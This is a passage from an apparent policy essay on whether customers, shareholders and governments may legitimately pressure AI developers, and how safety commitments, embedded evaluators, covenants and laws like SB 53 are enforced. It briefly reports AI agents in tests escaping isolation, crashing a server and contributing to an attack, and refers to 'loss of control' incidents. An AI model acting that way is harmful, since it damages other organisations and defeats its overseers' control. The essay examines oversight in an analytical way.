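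A defender of Hussain could reply, with some justification, that motive still matters because someone who sets out to change other people's conduct claims a kind of authority over them that a bargain hunter does not. But his exemption has a strange result when applied to AI. Suppose one bank demands that a developer run more safety tests for the sake of the public, while another demands 90 days' guaranteed notice before the developer withdraws any model. The second bank is exempt because it only wants reliable service, even though its demand could keep a dangerous model in use. The first bank must satisfy all six conditions. Pressure to weaken a safety commitment is often purely commercial, so Hussain's rule would often subject it to much less scrutiny than pressure to strengthen one.

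Others reject the democratic conditions altogether. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, argues that consumers may bring about positive change without democratic procedure, as long as they respect other moral limits. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, even accept Hussain's unflattering comparison and defend "market vigilantism". But people disagree about what counts as positive change. Stanford CDDRL's event notice *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the question of whether consumers who may press companies to cut carbon emissions may also press pharmacies to stop selling the morning-after pill.

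It seems more sensible to tie the duties to power than to motive. A person who cancels a subscription has almost no effect alone and owes nobody an explanation. Anthropic's five largest customers each spend on average as much as several million of its small ones. If several customers that large agreed on a demand, they would be making policy for everyone who uses Claude. Whether they want safety or speed, they should then do roughly what Hussain asks, which is to make the demand public, give reasons others could accept, and give way if a legislature settles the question. This keeps his concern about unequal power without requiring anyone to examine a buyer's motives.

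### What shareholders may ask for

Shareholders have a claim on a company that customers lack, because they own part of it. Milton Friedman's 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* argues that managers work for these owners, who usually want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In Friedman's view, a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments. Owners who care about the cause could instead donate to it themselves.

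Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) agrees with Friedman that managers should serve shareholders, but points out that shareholders have ethical concerns as well as financial ones. Friedman's division of labour works if shareholders can undo a company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but often they can't. In one of the paper's examples, a shareholder worried about mass shootings would do better if Walmart stopped selling high-capacity magazines than if it sold them and she gave her share of the profit to a gun-control charity.

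Suppose a developer could spend $50 million to isolate its tests properly and so prevent an escape that would do $200 million of damage to other companies. If it paid out the $50 million as dividends instead, shareholders who gave it all to the victims would cover only a quarter of the damage, so shareholders who care about the victims should want the company to isolate the tests. The case is even clearer if someone steals a dangerous model, because no donation can bring it back.

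Hart and Zingales therefore wanted companies to let shareholders vote on such questions. They also warned of "amoral drift" in takeovers. Each small shareholder may accept the highest bid without feeling responsible for what the buyer does next, so a company owned mostly by decent people can end up in the hands of someone who ignores their values.

Friedman's objection is weaker against Anthropic than against an ordinary company that never warned its shareholders it might sacrifice profit. He accepted that people might set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its managers should then pursue that purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the investors whose money it spent by delaying a model in November 2026 had not been promised maximum profit.

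The dispute is about what managers owe shareholders. Even if Hart and Zingales are right, shareholders' votes give a company's decision input legitimacy only among its owners. Those votes depend on wealth, and most of the people an accident would harm have no vote. Friedman left protecting those people to the government, which is reasonable only if the government writes adequate rules and companies don't spend their profits on weakening them.

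### Pulling the lever the other way

People tend to object less to unaccountable power when they like what it is used for. One check is to imagine the same party applying the same pressure for the opposite purpose. If that seems unacceptable, then either the pressure is objectionable in both cases or the cases differ in some way besides purpose. Anyone who defends one and condemns the other should be able to say what that difference is.

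Suppose a later US administration wanted stricter usage limits than an AI developer was willing to impose. Few people would object if it stopped buying from the developer. But it might also designate the company a supply-chain risk and tell military suppliers to drop it even for civilian work. Anyone who welcomed that after condemning the Pentagon's use of the same measures against Anthropic in 2026 would be judging the government's demand rather than the means used to enforce it. Judge Lin's distinction between a government's power as a buyer and its power to punish is useful here because it applies whatever the government wants. Supporters of the D.C. Circuit's September decision should also ask whether they would accept a secretary of defence with opposite views excluding suppliers over their usage terms.

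SoftBank tied its investment in OpenAI to a new corporate structure. An investor could equally have offered billions of dollars on condition that the nonprofit gained stronger control. Open Philanthropy came close to doing this in 2017, when its grant led to a board seat. If one condition is acceptable, so is the other, provided that OpenAI is free to refuse and charity regulators can review the result.

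Microsoft's job offer is harder to judge. If the board had kept a chief executive who skipped safety tests, and Microsoft had pressed him to resign by offering to hire the whole staff, many people who deplored its conduct in 2023 would probably have approved. To be consistent, they would have to base their complaint on the merits of Altman's dismissal, or on how easily a rich company could overpower the board. Microsoft's private comments on possible directors look bad in either case, because nobody outside the conversation could object to them until a lawsuit made them public.

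Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok until its developer limited sexual images. Another government might block a chatbot until its developer removed a safeguard, such as one that kept the chatbot from helping police identify the government's critics. Most people would accept that a state may generally decide what companies sell to its residents, but not that it may demand help in persecuting them. The first demand adds a safeguard and the second removes one, but the second also fails Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of minimal moral acceptability. Imagining the reverse case still suggests which protections one would want if an unfriendly government had the power to block: a published law, written reasons and a court that can overturn the order.

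The test can mislead if mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. A developer that delays a model too long can still release it, but it may be unable to recall a stolen model or undo the damage from an attack. Someone who believes this can accept more pressure for caution than for speed without being inconsistent. Someone who expects AI to find cures for common diseases will answer that delay also does irreversible harm, because people die waiting for those cures. This disagreement is largely about facts. It affects how much evidence a demand needs, but it gives neither side a reason to accept punishing a company for its public criticism.

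### Developers have no public mandate either

The obvious objection to all of these restrictions on outside parties is that nobody elected Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. If investors, customers and foreign governments hold back because they lack a mandate, the decisions stay with a few executives who also lack one. The America First Policy Institute made a version of this argument in support of the Pentagon when it complained that unelected executives should not have a say in military policy.

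The objection is right that leaving developers alone is not neutral, because the people a model may harm have consented to neither the developer's judgement nor an investor's. But an outside party doesn't gain a mandate by being able to overrule a developer that lacks one. If Microsoft overrules OpenAI, one unelected company's judgement replaces another's, and the public has no more say than before.

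Whether pressure is legitimate also depends on what the developer is deciding. Outside parties have a better case for pressing a developer that endangers others than for forcing one to take part in something it thinks wrong. A company that releases a model capable of breaking into hospitals' computer systems imposes a risk on strangers, while one that declines to sell surveillance tools is mostly deciding what it will do itself, which requires little authority. This distinction supports Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits, but Anthropic could not use it to reject demands to improve its own tests after its models broke into other organisations' systems.

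Under Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of comparative benefit, legitimacy depends on the available alternatives. Where no public authority can act, pressure from an imperfect outsider may be better than none. The case for outside pressure weakens once a competent regulator has dealt with the issue. A decision by elected politicians not to regulate is harder to interpret. It may reflect the voters' considered view that developers should be free to choose, or only successful lobbying by the companies. Either way, it doesn't settle the matter for people in other countries, who had no vote.

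Demands for disclosure are easier to justify than demands for a particular decision. An outside party that insists on a particular testing method or chief executive substitutes its own judgement for the developer's. If it instead insists that the developer publish its test results, the developer still decides, and more people can contest the decision, including people with no leverage of their own. Buchanan and Keohane think institutions without voters depend on such outsiders, who check and explain what insiders say and whose interests don't coincide too closely with the institution's. A published test could help an attacker, but a developer can give the sensitive parts to an evaluator it didn't choose instead of publishing them.

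A company that could stop a dangerous project does not necessarily have a duty to do so. Buchanan and Keohane call this mistake "duty dumping", which means assigning a responsibility to whoever has the resources without asking how to share the burden fairly. TSMC could probably slow every leading developer by refusing to make their chips. But its managers don't know how to judge whether a model is safe, and nobody has given them a procedure for deciding or given others a way to appeal. If they used that power once, even for a good reason, governments and investors with other aims would have a strong incentive to gain control of it.

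## Do commitments won by pressure last, and can the pressure be given a mandate?

Outside parties usually win promises from AI developers while the public is paying attention, but the developers have to keep those promises later, when doing so may be harder and fewer people are watching.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to make eight public promises about AI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting what the models could do, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

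Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They then searched material the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own documents, without leaks or news reports, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

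The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The scores could also be too generous, because a company may have published a safeguard it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making such promises, what they did about each one and whether it led them to change anything.

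The administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it left office 18 months after the first promises. The promises were never cancelled, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

### Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published eight versions.

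Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully kept this promise, because it had defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the tests that would give early warning of them. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The change appeared in a marked-up document but not on the main page listing the revisions.

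Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote contained an escape clause, though many people had understood the pledge as unconditional. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

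Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic has not promised to wait if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. It can still choose to wait, and it did postpone a training run in November 2026, but Amodei presented the measures he announced then mostly as an experiment.

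Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.
- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they gave Anthropic a weak case for asking others to act.
- American politics had turned against regulation.
- Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone. A RAND report describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

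Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has an incentive to deny crossing it.

Critics accept some of this but object to how Anthropic had described the old pledge. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls that Anthropic employees never said the policy depended on what rivals did, and argues that the company could have written that condition into it. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will now weaken their own frameworks without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced as compensation, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have followed. They may be right, but a pledge to pause is only useful if the developer keeps it when pausing is expensive.

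No investor or customer is publicly known to have asked for this change. The new version took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the Pentagon's demands concerned usage limits, which Anthropic sets in a separate policy. At least one of the goals that accompanied the rewrite also dates from five days before the ultimatum. Rivals had weakened the commitment just by moving quickly. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

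### What makes a promise harder to reverse

A promise is harder for a developer to abandon if its terms are precise, outsiders can check compliance, someone is entitled to enforce it, and breaking it has consequences. The pause pledge was weak in all four respects. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether it had crossed a threshold, it judged its own compliance, nobody outside could make it pause, and breaking the pledge risked only its reputation.

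Precision helps less without the other three. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with several months of outsiders' results. The goal was unusually clear, but Anthropic made the comparison itself and could have changed the target without penalty.

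Making promises enforceable can also lead developers to promise less. California's SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and the EU's rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, the new document omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical threshold and mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. A developer with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises out of the one the state enforces, and so remain free to drop them.

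The table compares the main ways of giving someone a formal role in enforcing a safety commitment, with Anthropic's policy as a baseline.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Whom the enforcer answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's managers and board | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust, which elects most directors, and shareholders |
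| Safety covenant | The lender, investor or supplier | Both parties, usually in private | Its own owners |
| Embedded evaluation | Nobody can compel a remedy, but the evaluator can publish or leave | The developer and the evaluator | Its own board and funders |
| Terms of OpenAI's restructuring | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The two offices and OpenAI together | Voters and the courts |
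| White House accord | Nobody | The signatories | Nobody |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The legislature, though a developer may rewrite its own framework | Voters and the courts |

### Safety covenants

A covenant is a promise in a loan or other contract that gives the other party a remedy if the borrower or supplier breaks it. Lenders commonly use covenants to limit how much more a company may borrow. A safety covenant might require a developer to obtain an outside evaluator's report before each large training run. No frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted such a covenant.

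Anthropic's notes to Broadcom already use a similar mechanism, with an interest rate that rises if the company misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion and the rate rose by one percentage point after a missed evaluation, it would pay an extra $420 million a year. In the p × L rule, such a contract would fix L in advance and bring p close to one, because the increase would be automatic. Anthropic's policy already requires a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to check major contracts for consistency with the policy, so reviewing such a clause would already be that officer's job.

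Lenders can also waive covenants, and they often do when enforcement would hurt the borrower's ability to repay. Since 2017 banks have made many loans whose interest rate depends on environmental targets, but critics say the rate adjustments are usually tiny and the targets easy. A lender to an AI developer would have the same reasons to be lenient, and the public might never learn of a waiver.

Allowing a cloud company to suspend service after a breach would create a stronger penalty, but it would be dangerous if the cloud company competed with the developer. Google could use this right against Anthropic just as Anthropic was about to release a better model than Google's. It would be safer if an evaluator that neither company controls decided whether a breach had occurred, any penalty went to a safety fund instead of the supplier, and both companies had to publish waivers.

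### Evaluators inside the company

The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that testing only the finished model may miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before release, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. An embedded evaluator can watch training, talk to staff and check whether the monitoring systems are on.

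Anthropic's arrangement with METR had its first large test in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

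Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which they would not learn from most companies' own safety reports. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. Outsiders will also find it hard to assess Anthropic's reason for the redactions, because the same secret can be both commercially valuable and dangerous to publish. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish before the deal was reached, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

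OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter terms. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. That is true, and it is partly why OpenAI could write its own standards.

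Money also threatens evaluators' independence. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. At OpenAI, the evaluator Goodfire will write mainly for the company's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work.

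Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The trust is part of Anthropic's own structure but separate from its managers, who can no longer choose a friendly reviewer on their own.

### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block its restructuring in 2025, a change its investors had demanded. The two offices used that leverage to obtain 20 concessions, which they set out in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. One is the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain describes the other main ones:

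- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can stop a model's release.
- Within a year, at least two directors must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.
- It must adopt its 2018 charter as its guiding principles, including the promise to assist a rival that is close to AGI.

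The last of these reinforced the promise that Amodei had fought for in 2019. The committee also has at least some real power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

By September 2026 the coalition saw warning signs that OpenAI was not meeting the terms. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI had also not appointed a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, though it still had until late October. It had added two people to both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, and each of them runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

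The coalition raises a more serious question about the Hugging Face incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, days before the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this in time. The coalition is a long-standing critic of the restructuring and acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. Its evidence raises doubts about OpenAI's compliance but does not establish a breach.

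California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But the reported grounds don't include the 2025 terms, so no court is known to have tested whether those terms can force OpenAI to change a decision.

The attorneys general nevertheless have the strongest position of the enforcers considered here. They can investigate and go to court, and voters can remove them from office. But they run general law offices with few AI specialists, and they need information from the company they supervise. They also had the most leverage before they approved the restructuring.

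### The White House accord and California's law

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. He said he would name someone to oversee it, though that person could not fine a company for ignoring it.

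The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its embedded assessments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord but not Altman's pledge 17 days earlier to give evaluators the same access as an employee. A company can use a vague agreement with the government as an excuse to drop a more demanding promise to the public.

The Federal Trade Commission could partly enforce such commitments, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. It might have a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor, but it would have a much weaker case against a company that openly hired an undemanding one.

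SB 53 goes further, because California's attorney general can enforce it. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about it. They may change the framework, but within 30 days they must publish any important change and the reasons for it. A developer can therefore no longer drop a promise as quietly as Anthropic dropped part of its ASL-4 commitment. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

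The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies it covers. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Congress can also override a state law. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 would have replaced a good deal of state AI law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thought some of its provisions were stronger than those in a rival bill, but that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

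### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Giving private evaluators a legal role would make them more accountable, since a legislature could define their duties and a regulator could remove them. It would also privatise part of regulation. AI developers would pay the evaluators who decide whether the public is safe, which would give the evaluators a reason to please them.

Financial auditing shows how much harm conflicts of interest can do. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. A similar rule for AI could disqualify Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while the two companies run a joint business.

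The best evidence on how to design such a system comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

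A government could do the same for AI by charging every large developer a fee and assigning evaluators from an approved list. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because anyone with the right instrument can recheck a pollution reading, while experts disagree about how to test whether a model is deceptive. Very few organisations can do this work, so random assignment might offer little variety. The evaluators might also lobby for rules that require more of their services, whether or not those rules make anyone safer.

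These problems are more manageable if the evaluator reports its findings and a public authority decides. Amodei's proposal of 30 November is close to this. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a release or even internal training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Companies could then appeal against the decision in court, and voters could hold a government responsible for it. But a developer that proposes its own regulation can also shape it. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's leaked bill set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model.

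Large customers and lenders could fix the conflict of interest without waiting for Congress. Several of them could jointly choose and pay an evaluator, and require the developer to give it access as a condition of their business. They would share the cost, and the evaluator would not depend on the developer for its fee. It would still answer only to the group that hired it, unless the group agreed to publish its findings.
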